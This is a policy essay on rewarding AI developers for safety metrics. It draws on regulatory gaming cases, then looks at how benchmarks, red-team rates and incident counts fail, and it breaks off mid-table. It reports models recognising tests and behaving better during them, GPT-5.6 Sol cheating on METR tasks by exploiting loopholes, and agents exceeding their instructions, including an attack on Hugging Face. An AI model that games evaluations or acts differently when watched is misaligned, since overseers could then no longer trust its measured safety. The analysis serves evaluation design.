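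Even if the authority doesn't pay for measured safety work, the market will still pay AI developers to launch capable models, and this competes with both measured and unmeasured safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by making competing tasks less attractive, and that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. A regulator could, for example, require a minimum period of testing before a launch. They also show that it helps to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and to offer strong incentives only to the first. A bounty for outside testers fits this advice, because a tester who is paid for each flaw has no long-term research to neglect.

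### Goodhart's law

People often summarize the problem as Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Before anyone pays for a score, well-run firms may do well on both measured and unmeasured work, so the score is a fair guide to both. Once the score earns money, a firm can raise it without doing the unmeasured work, and the correlation breaks down. So even if a measure tracked safety in the past, a regulator doesn't yet know whether it is safe to pay firms for scoring well on it.

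The law describes a tendency, and the cases below differ in how far the measure failed and how much harm followed.

### Firms that supplied their own scores

Southern California Edison, an electricity company, began earning rewards for customer satisfaction and employee safety in 1997. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) explains how both formulas worked and how Edison's staff gamed them.

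To measure customer satisfaction, an outside firm, Maritz, telephoned customers and asked them to rate the service from 1 to 5, or "5+" if they were delighted. The target was for 64 per cent of them, later raised to 69 per cent, to answer 5 or 5+. Edison neither gained nor lost money if the result was within three percentage points of the target. Beyond that range, it gained or lost $2 million for each point, up to $10 million a year.

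The score was an average across four areas of the business, including planning, the department that designs electrical connections for new buildings and road works. Maritz interviewed 1,357 planning customers in 2002. On those figures, each customer who answered 5 instead of 4 earned Edison roughly $37,000 more whenever the average was in the paying range.

Planners entered the telephone numbers that Maritz would call. If they expected a complaint, some left the number blank, scrambled the digits or put in a toll-free number that they knew Maritz would reject. Others substituted their own number, a relative's, or one from a "5+ Customer List". A former vice-president told the company's lawyers he was sure that every planner had entered a wrong digit at some point. Planners also gave customers pens, coffee cups and golf balls printed with "5+ Customer Satisfaction", and some told them that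 anything below a 5 counted as a failure. Meter readers could leave out angry customers even more easily, because a customer entered the survey only if the meter reader pressed a button after talking to them.

Edison argued that none of this changed the result. Its statistician found no sign of falsification in the pattern of scores, and scores hardly moved in 2004 and 2005, after the company stopped the practices. Edison also pointed out that Maritz interviewed only 1.6 per cent of the customers on its lists, so a planner would have to tamper with about 62 records to affect one interview.

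The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Maritz received 83,791 planning records in 2002, and planners could have raised the overall average a point by removing about 4,500 unhappy customers. Edison's own analysis found no innocent explanation for 7,694 of that year's rejected records, although this does not prove that anyone falsified them. The Commission relied mainly on the fact that satisfaction rose by 20 to 30 per cent even though half of the experienced planners had left in 1996 and the workload had grown. It concluded that only manipulation could explain the rise. That is plausible, but the steady scores in 2004 and 2005 are some evidence against it. The Commission had stronger support for its finding that the data were too unreliable to justify any reward.

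The safety formula counted injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, including those that needed only first aid. Between 1997 and 2002, the first-aid cases Edison reported fell from 511 to 72, and the more serious cases from 702 to 299. Minor injuries should far outnumber serious ones, but Edison reported fewer minor injuries than serious ones every year, and the Commission did not stop the rewards. Records from one site, Mohave, later showed 185 first-aid cases in 2002 that were missing from the company's total of 72.

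Some of this was poor record-keeping, since Edison had never set up a system to collect all first-aid cases. It had also missed many in the years used to set the target, so nobody can work out what an accurate score would have been. But employees also told investigators that safety bonuses discouraged them from reporting injuries, particularly when one report could cost the whole team its bonus. Some treated themselves or took sick leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine* reports that safety managers at the San Onofre nuclear plant pressed doctors to use adhesive strips instead of stitches. Under California's rules, a wound closed with strips counts as first aid, while stitches make it a recordable injury. Edison's formula added both kinds together, so the switch should not have improved the score, but first-aid cases often went uncounted.

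The scheme ran for seven years before anonymous letters to a senior vice-president exposed the survey tampering. An internal review after the first letter concluded that any problems were accidental. The Commission ordered Edison to refund $48 million in rewards and give up another $35 million it had claimed. Edison also had to refund $32.7 million that customers had paid towards staff bonuses and pay a $30 million fine.

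Southern Water, a water company in the south of England, falsified its results to avoid penalties. Avoiding a penalty is worth as much to a firm as earning a reward of the same size. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, penalised the company for underperformance under a system of price reviews, based partly on how well its sewage works complied with their environmental permits. Compliance depended on samples of the treated water. Ofwat (2019) found that employees, including senior managers, had deliberately prevented samples from being taken. The company then reported the false results to Ofwat and the Environment Agency.

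Wallin's *Breakdown* reports that by January 2019, Southern Water had identified 991 actual or possible breaches of permit conditions at 245 treatment works. Ofwat also found that the works had released sewage before fully treating it. Honest figures would have alerted the regulator to equipment that needed money, so the false figures both hid the damage and let it continue.

Southern Water had to return £91.2 million to customers, equal to the penalties it had escaped between 2010 and 2017. Ofwat set a further penalty of £37.7 million but took only £3 million in cash. It deducted £31.7 million for rebates the company offered customers and another £3 million because the company repaid them early. The company also agreed to withhold staff bonuses tied to personal wastewater targets whenever it missed its own commitments.

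These sums were large, but not large enough to make misreporting a bad bet in advance. A company that expects to keep £91.2 million if undetected, and to lose £37.7 million on top of repayment if caught, gains on average unless the chance of being caught is above about 71 per cent. This calculation leaves out criminal liability, which the Environment Agency was investigating separately, and damage to the company's reputation. An authority that relies on a firm's own data needs either frequent checks or a penalty several times the gain.

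### Accurate scores that miss the danger

A formula can fail without anyone tampering with the data. In April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. Its owner, Transocean, paid its most senior managers two thirds of their maximum safety bonus for that year, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). The company told shareholders that, by its own statistics, 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history".

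The bonus depended on two numbers, the rate of recordable incidents per hours worked and a rate meant to reflect how severe incidents could have been. In a company with many rigs, both mostly reflect falls, cuts and dropped tools. A well can be close to blowing out on a rig that has had no injuries for months. Transocean had some warning of this, because in 2009 it had announced its best injury rate so far even though four of its workers died in accidents that year.

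The formula was only part of the problem, because the people who approved the payment had the power to look beyond the two rates. Such discretion can correct a misleading number only if the assessors are willing to use it. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, asked the company to explain how the committees that set executive pay had used their discretion over the safety part of the bonus. It asked for the record of past deaths and a comparison between Deepwater Horizon and about 130 other rigs.

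Nuclear regulators had seen a related danger two decades earlier. Several US states rewarded electricity companies for keeping their nuclear plants running, usually by setting a target for the capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant produces. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final policy statement on economic performance incentives, in the version staff submitted for approval in May 1991, warned that such schemes could tempt a company to postpone a shutdown or hurry repairs.

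It was especially concerned about sharp thresholds. Suppose a company owes $20 million if its plant finishes the year below 70 per cent. In December the plant is at 69.9 per cent and a valve needs repair. Delaying the repair for a few days to reach the target would save the company $20 million. If the company instead paid $1 million for each point below the target, the missing tenth of a point would cost it only $100,000, and it would have little reason to delay. The Commission recommended a broad "null zone", another name for a dead band, and a rolling average over three or four years. The longer period gives credit for maintenance, which reduces output in the month it is done but raises it over several years by preventing breakdowns.

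The Commission also objected to states basing payments on its own inspection ratings. Inspectors wrote these to direct a company's attention to the causes of its problems. If payments depended on the ratings, the company might work on "improving the numerical scores instead of addressing the underlying issues". The ratings were expert judgements, which suggests that a formula can distort judgements as easily as measurements.

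The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Policy Statement on the Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1990) was a precaution, not a response to an accident. The Commission believed that the incentive schemes then in force had little influence on reactor safety, and most of the state regulators who commented said that sensible schemes did no harm. According to the note attached to the draft, Chairman Carr had considered a statement unnecessary at the time. The Commission also thought that a good scheme could help, because fixing recurring faults makes a plant both safer and more profitable. Pacific Gas and Electric made this case for its Diablo Canyon plant, where a 28-year settlement left the company to bear the cost of long breakdowns.

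### Paying for fewer power cuts

Britain's formula for reducing power cuts has been more successful. The companies that own the local wires can charge more if their customers have fewer and shorter power cuts than a target, and must charge less if they miss the target. The consultancy CEPA's *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), commissioned by the energy regulator Ofgem, covers this incentive as part of a larger system of price controls. CEPA found that energy network companies had generally improved against their targets, while most expected to spend less than Ofgem had allowed. The companies do not seem to have improved their scores by neglecting the other results that Ofgem required.

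The evidence is inconclusive. CEPA had only two years of data for the local electricity companies under the new controls, and it did not verify the figures, which Ofgem had collected from the companies. It also criticised Ofgem for basing the targets on outdated data, which meant that several companies were already beating them when the new period began. The Competition and Markets Authority, which hears appeals against Ofgem, had nonetheless upheld Ofgem's decision.

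In an invented example, a company used to have 60 interruptions a year for every 100 customers, and the regulator sets a target of 58. By the time the scheme starts, the company has already got down to 50. It then improves to 49 and collects a reward for beating the target by nine. The scheme does give the company an incentive to go from 50 to 49, because it earns more for each further reduction, but customers are also paying for eight reductions that were made before the scheme started.

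CEPA expects such errors to favour the companies more often than their customers, because the companies know more than Ofgem about what they can achieve. They will challenge targets that are too hard but not ones that are too easy. CEPA's remedies include using the latest data and, for some results, comparing companies with one another instead of with a fixed number. A comparative target moves as the industry improves, but it needs enough similar firms to compare, and there might not be enough of them in AI.

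### Conditions for a formula that works

How close the measure is to the goal matters most. Fewer power cuts are almost exactly what customers want, so a network company has few ways to improve its score without helping them. Transocean's injury rates were a poor measure of blowout risk, and counting injuries more accurately would not have fixed that. If an authority cannot find a measure that covers most of what it values, the model suggests paying little for performance on the measure it has, or nothing if the measured work would take people away from more valuable work.

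An authority can do more to limit a company's control over the evidence. Edison's planners chose which customers a surveyor could reach, and Southern Water's staff could stop a sample before anyone tested it. To prevent this, an authority can choose the sample itself and send its own staff to collect it without notice. British electricity network companies also report their own interruptions, but thousands of households know when the power goes out. Few people outside an AI company would notice if it reported a false score on a safety benchmark that it had run itself.

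Checking figures that don't affect the firm's reward also helps. For years, Edison's reports contained an impossible ratio of minor to serious injuries, which the Commission could have spotted without visiting any sites. Such cross-checks work best if the firm does not know which figures the authority will compare.

The shape of the payment matters less than these conditions, though it is the easiest part to change. A gradual conversion rule and a long measuring period reduce the temptation to cut corners just before a deadline, but they do not protect against false data. Edison's employees gamed its customer-satisfaction formula even though it paid by the point outside a dead band six points wide. The formula was not entirely gradual, however, because a poor result in any one area, or too many very low ratings, cancelled the whole reward.

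CEPA advised Ofgem to have a team look for ways to exploit each new scheme before introducing it. An experienced planner at Edison could probably have told such a team about the telephone numbers immediately.

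## What numbers can and cannot show about an AI developer's safety

An authority that wants a formula for AI safety must base it on something measurable, usually scores on safety tests, the success rate of deliberate attacks, the number of incidents, spending or staff, or a checklist of published practices. A developer can improve its score on any of these without making its models safer, sometimes with almost no effort.

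| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out | Cheapest way to improve the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark | Acceptable answers on a fixed set of tests | Dangers nobody wrote a test for | Train the model on the test questions or close copies |
| Success rate of attacks | Attempts that make a model break its rules | Attackers with more skill or patience | Block the attacks the testers are known to use |
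| Incident count | Reported cases of a model doing harm or exceeding its instructions | Cases nobody noticed or reported | Stop looking |
| Spending or staff | Money, people or computing power labelled "safety" | Whether the work achieved anything | Relabel product work |
| Checklist of practices | Published policies and procedures | Whether anyone follows them | Publish a document |

### What safety benchmarks measure

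Benchmarks are the obvious starting point because every model gets the same questions and a computer can usually mark the answers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary tests of ability don't. They calculated a single capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. These scores captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical and minus 100 per cent means that one is the reverse of the other.

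| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resisting manipulative prompts written by another AI model | −42.8% |
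| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated closely with capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. This comparison slightly overstates the paper's case, because it measured the safety benchmarks against a combined capability score, which contains less noise than a single benchmark and so tends to produce higher correlations.

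A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability doesn't prove that the benchmark is wrong, since a more capable model may really spread fewer misconceptions. But its developer was going to build a more capable model anyway, so rewarding the higher score would achieve nothing extra. WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge, has the opposite problem, because the easiest way to do well on it is to build an ignorant model. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also correlate poorly with capability.

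An authority could try to pay only for the part of a safety score that capability does not predict. If models of a certain capability usually refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests and one developer's model refuses 94 per cent, the reward would cover the four extra percentage points. The developer would then gain by making its model look less capable, which is easy because any model can give wrong answers.

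*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a more recent preprint by independent researchers, suggests that the correlation also depends on how a benchmark converts answers into a score. The researchers ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and identifies the unsafe ones. When the researchers averaged each model's accuracy on the safe records and its accuracy on the unsafe ones, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. When they counted only the safe records that a model correctly cleared, the correlation was 0.16.

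R-Judge's official score, called F1, has a worse problem. It combines recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches, with precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, and its score is

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. A developer could score higher than these five without using an AI model.

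The choice of benchmark can also decide who wins. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. It came second to last on resisting instructions hidden in the material it reads, and last on identifying safe records as safe in R-Judge. One reason may be that AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a weak model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

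*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disagreement between the rankings of 12 models on four benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means that all four rankings agree, they scored 0.10, while four random rankings would average 0.25. Wang and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect benchmarks that test different behaviour to agree, and that disagreement does not make any of them invalid. However, it does mean that an authority cannot treat the result of a single benchmark as a measure of overall safety.

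Small samples make such comparisons less reliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A regulator dealing with a handful of companies would often have no more than seven models to compare.

Many benchmarks also lack basic checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 conference papers and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks for language models. Only 16 per cent of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 53 per cent offered evidence that the test measures what it claims to measure, known as construct validity. Where papers defined what they were measuring, 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested, including definitions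 of "harmlessness". About 38 per cent reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the questions were in a model's training data.

Most of these benchmarks test general abilities, and only 8.1 per cent concern alignment. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

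*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 used prepared questions to test only for known dangers, while two looked for dangers that nobody had foreseen. Pass-or-fail rates were the main or only measure in 166, and only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm. A typical benchmark therefore counts an insulting joke as the same size of failure as instructions for making nerve gas.

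### Chatbot Arena and the value of extra tries

Chatbot Arena, a public contest with fresh questions every day, should be harder to game than a fixed list, but a developer could test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. In December 2024, Rehse and colleagues called it "difficult to game" and suggested using such contests to measure performance in their milestone programme. Four months later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there shortly before it released Llama 4.

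Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score helps a developer even if the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. If the luck in each score has a standard deviation of ten points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

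Arena, which runs the contest, replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, and a good reason not to pay developers for their rank. Arena estimated that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also said that a policy it published in March 2024 allows any developer to test privately.

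Singh and colleagues' estimate of the gain is hard to rely on. One passage puts it at about 100 points for 10 versions and another at about 50 points for 20, and Arena objects that the figure simply reflects the spread they assumed in their simulation. Several of them also work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But their basic point still holds, that developers have an incentive to submit dozens of models and keep only the best result. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's initial response skipped over this incentive.

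Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The new votes would eventually correct the ranking, but a milestone programme that pays the first developer to reach a threshold could pay for a lucky score before they arrived. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, and a reward scheme would need both rules.

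Developers can also train a model for a particular test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena notes that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the gain on Arena itself might be smaller.

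### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. Engineers had to write that software, whereas an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

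Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1 per cent of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.1 per cent. If the next version recognises 99 per cent, the measured rate falls to 0.01 per cent. A formula based on the measured rate would reward the developer for a tenfold improvement in safety, even though the model still breaks its rules in 1 per cent of real tasks.

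More realistic tests should reduce the problem, since Li and colleagues found that the realism of the test environment systematically affects how safe agents appear. But the most serious dangers are difficult to test realistically. Wang and colleagues used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information, and the models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse. Those models may be more dangerous, or they may have been better at playing along with a story, and the scores alone cannot show which.

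Testers can look for clues in the model's written reasoning if the developer gives them access, but they have to interpret what they read, so the result is no longer purely a calculation.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into a related difficulty in June when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its test more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, Sol exploited loopholes in the tasks. The test measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

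METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, and R&D World reports a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

A time horizon measures capability, but an authority might use one to decide which models need the strictest safeguards. If the threshold were 24 hours, Sol would fall below it under METR's usual rule and above it under either of the others. The usual rule also makes a model look less capable the more often METR catches it cheating, and cheating is not a good reason to relax safeguards. An authority could choose the rule in advance, but someone would still have to decide which attempts were cheating. Sol's case was further complicated because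 METR had received sensitive information from OpenAI, whose communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

### Counting successful attacks

An authority can also use red teaming to measure how often testers get a model to break its rules. One advantage over many benchmarks is that a good score probably reflects some deliberate safety work, since Ren and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, did not rise with capability. Rehse and colleagues also thought that results from a varied group of testers were "unlikely to be gameable", because a developer can't rely on preparing for one style of attack.

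The score still depends on who attacks the model and how hard they try. Li and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4o completed 48 to 55 per cent of AgentHarm's harmful tasks when simply asked, and 73 per cent when the testers added a standard jailbreak. A developer that chooses or pays the testers can therefore improve its score by finding less persistent ones.

A low success rate per attempt may also make a model look safer than it is against attackers who try repeatedly. A developer could truthfully advertise that its model resists 99 per cent of attacks, but if each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

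To estimate the harm in real use, an authority also needs to know how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of each kind of request that a model fails to refuse by how common that kind is. Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of requests for help with one crime and 99 per cent for another, but the first accounts for one request in 100,000 and the second for one in 1,000. In every million requests, the model will help with the first crime twice and the second ten times. A formula based on refusal rates would treat the first crime as the bigger problem, which is wrong unless that crime is at least five times as serious. Usually only the developer has good figures on what its users ask.

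### How much a clean record proves

The most serious harms are ones that an authority hopes never to see in a test. If a model fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, an authority can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is a single failure. Even one in a million may be too high, because a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day.

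The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million variations on 1,000 questions provide far less evidence than three million different questions. If the model recognises the tests, more trials don't help. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so the developer can't simply add its results to those of the old one.

Comparing developers is even harder. If two equally safe developers run the same number of trials and have nine failures between them, chance alone will produce a split of six to three or wider about half the time. A formula that pays the developer with fewer failures would therefore often choose the winner by chance.

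Engineers in other industries estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into steps and estimating the chance of each. Yu and colleagues recommend this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for AI. Suppose one user in 100,000 asks for help with a serious attack, the model answers one such request in 100, and a separate monitoring system misses one dangerous answer in ten. Multiplying these gives one failure per 100 million users, and thousands of trials may be enough to estimate each of the last two steps. But the steps may not be independent. A request disguised well enough to get an answer from the model may also get past the monitor. If the monitor misses nine in ten of those answers, the true risk is nine times higher.

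### Incident counts and the price of honesty

An advantage of using incidents to measure safety is that they happen in the real world. An authority could deduct part of a reward each time a developer's model causes harm or does something nobody authorised. But the developer is often the first to learn of an incident, and may be the only one who ever does.

Suppose developer A's agents exceed their instructions 20 times in a year, and A detects and reports 18 of those cases. Developer B's agents do so 60 times, but B has little monitoring and reports only six. If a formula deducts $1 million for each report, A loses $18 million and B loses $6 million. B does better despite having more incidents because it knows about fewer of them. The formula also gives A a reason to cut its monitoring budget.

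In 2026, developers reported some embarrassing incidents of their own. Anthropic told the US government about the model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. OpenAI published a report on the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside experts also investigated that attack. A reward for having few incidents would have penalized both companies for their openness, while a company that kept quiet could have collected the full amount. CNA's reporting on late disclosures suggests that developers are tempted to delay even without such a reward. Anyone designing a formula would also have to decide whether the visa applications counted as one incident or 20.

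Penalties for concealing incidents could help if outsiders have a reasonable chance of discovering the concealment. If reporting an incident costs a developer $1 million, and outsiders uncover one in five hidden incidents, the penalty must be more than $5 million for hiding an incident to cost more on average than reporting it. If an incident leaves no trace outside the company, there may be no realistic penalty large enough to deter the developer from hiding it.

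Keeping the number of self-reported incidents out of the formula would be safer. An authority could reward prompt and complete reports and penalise developers for incidents that someone else discovers first. It could limit the rewards so that a developer doesn't profit from having more incidents. Counts would still be useful for spotting patterns. A sudden rise might mean that a model had become more dangerous or that its developer had installed a better monitoring system, and an investigator could find out which.

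### Spending, staff and published practices

Spending is easier to audit than safety, which is why tax credits are based on it, but it measures effort at best. A developer will appear to care less about safety if it finds a cheaper way to test its models, and more if it pays its safety researchers twice as much for the same work.

It is also hard to decide which work to label as safety research, as the example of relabelled product work showed. Delaney and colleagues say that there is no clear boundary between research on safety and research on capabilities. They had difficulty even counting published papers. An error in their code left relevant papers out of an earlier version of their survey, and they had to put papers that fitted several categories into just one. A developer claiming a reward would also have a commercial interest in the total, which they did not.

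Counting staff or computing power has similar weaknesses. A company can give an engineer a new job title without changing the engineer's work. A share also depends on the total it is measured against. Arbel quotes OpenAI's promise to give its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power "we've secured to date". A company could keep such a promise in full, and the team's share would still fall to 2 per cent if the company's total computing power later grew tenfold.

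Spending figures are more useful for detecting neglect than for ranking developers. A developer that spends almost nothing on safety is unlikely to be doing much, however good its public statements are. Beyond some minimum, spending is a poor guide to which developer is doing better.

Checklists ask whether a developer has safeguards such as a policy on dangerous capabilities, a way for staff to report concerns and an agreement with outside testers. Anyone can check whether a document exists, and a missing policy is informative. But publishing a policy takes little effort, and once every developer has one, the checklist no longer distinguishes between them. Judging whether the policy works requires more evidence than a checklist provides.

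Some practices deserve credit because they let others check a developer's claims. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, considers transparency and access for independent researchers relevant to safety for this reason, but warns against counting them as evidence that a model behaves well. If a scheme adds points for openness to points for test results, a very open developer with a dangerous model may get the same total as a secretive developer with a safer one.

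### Where numbers work well

Measurements are most informative when the question is narrow. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a jailbreak test that also measures whether models comply with harmful requests. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The estimate is uncertain (the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97), but it suggests that two tests of much the same hazard can agree reasonably well. An authority would have better evidence for paying developers for "fewer answers to this class of dangerous request" than for "more safety".

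Numbers can also show change over time if the test stays comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that combining all results into one safety score makes such comparisons brittle and hides the reason for a change. If a model gets better at refusing dangerous requests and worse at protecting private data, a combined score may not move, but separate results would show both changes.

Hidden questions make it harder to train on the test, but they don't protect against evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested), and they can leak as developers take the test repeatedly. The organisers can replace some questions each year and keep others, to tell whether models have improved or the new questions are easier. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses hidden questions and gives chatbots a grade. Basing rewards on grades avoids paying for differences of a fraction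 of a point, though a developer just below the next grade has a strong incentive to gain that fraction.

It also helps to test a single model with and without a safety technique. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which is supposed to measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across different language models, the score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, so it mostly measured how much each model knew. On a single model, researchers can use it to compare two ways of improving calibration fairly. An authority could pay for a technique that halves a model's dangerous answers without making the model less useful, and it would not have to decide which company is safest.

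## How an expert panel turns evidence into money

When no test suits the work, an authority can ask experts to judge it. The energy regulator Ofgem did this from 2008 to 2021 with its gas Discretionary Reward Scheme. The four companies that run Britain's local gas pipes could earn money for improving gas safety, helping poor households and protecting the environment. According to Ofgem's *Decision on RIIO-GD1 Gas Discretionary Reward Scheme 2013-15* (2015), these areas "cannot be easily measured" or rewarded by more mechanical means.

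Carbon monoxide is a good example. Faulty boilers and other appliances can give off this invisible, odourless gas. It was killing about 20 people a year in 2010, according to Ofgem's *Update on GDN work on Carbon Monoxide safety and way forward* (a GDN is a gas distribution network). A company serving a quarter of the country would expect about five deaths a year in its area, and chance alone could easily make that two or eight. If the company's safety campaign saved one life a year, the figures would not show it for a long time.

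### From application to customers' bills

At first, Ofgem offered the companies up to £4 million a year between them. From 2013 it offered up to £4 million every three years, or £12 million over RIIO-GD1, the eight-year price control that limited what they could charge. Ofgem allowed them £16.8 billion for those eight years, so the scheme was worth at most 7p for every £100 of that allowance.

Under Ofgem's *Arrangements for the 2018 Gas Discretionary Reward Scheme (DRS) under RIIO-GD1* (2018), a company first had to describe its work in up to two pages for each of three categories: environmental, social and carbon monoxide safety. The four companies could add four pages per category on projects they had carried out together.

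Ofgem's staff then checked four minimum requirements. A company needed sound project management with support from senior staff, indicators for monitoring its projects' impact, and evidence that it had consulted the people concerned. Its projects also had to be a marked improvement on earlier ones and could not already be funded through the price control or another incentive. This last requirement was the scheme's baseline and protected customers from paying twice. All four companies passed the check in 2015, 2018 and 2021.

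Next, each company answered the panel's questions for 15 to 20 minutes. An Ofgem employee chaired the panel without voting. Five other experts sat on it in 2015, including officials from the water, rail and workplace safety regulators, but only three did in 2018 and 2021. Two of the companies had wanted longer sessions or a site visit, but Ofgem (2013) replied that the panel would not have time for visits. In 2018, the three experts judged three years of a company's work mainly from six pages about that company, twelve pages about joint projects and the short question session.

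Ofgem asked the panel to consider whether a project was an example of best practice, was embedded in the company's wider business, had support from outside organisations and had brought measurable benefits. Ofgem attached no points to these considerations, although most of the companies had asked for more transparent scoring. By 2021, the panel was scoring each company in four equally weighted categories, the original three plus joint work, and the scores determined the rewards.

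Ofgem was free to reject the panel's recommendations, but it accepted them in all three rounds from 2015. It then let each company add its reward to what it charged customers. The 2015 rewards reached bills in 2017/18.

### The awards of 2015 and 2021

In 2015, Ofgem paid out £3.05 million of the £4 million available.

| Company, 2015 | Environmental | Social | Carbon monoxide safety | Joint work | Total |
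|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales & West Utilities | £400,000 | £200,000 | £300,000 | £100,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Northern Gas Networks | £300,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 | £800,000 |
| SGN | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 | £700,000 |
| National Grid (later Cadent) | £150,000 | £150,000 | £150,000 | £100,000 | £550,000 |

Six years later it paid out £2.675 million, divided much more evenly, according to Ofgem's *Decision on the 2021 RIIO-GD1 Gas Discretionary Reward Scheme (DRS)* (2021).

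| Company, 2021 | Environmental | Social | Carbon monoxide safety | Joint work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Gas Networks | £225,000 | £212,500 | £175,000 | £100,000 | £712,500 |
| Wales & West Utilities | £187,500 | £162,500 | £212,500 | £100,000 | £662,500 |
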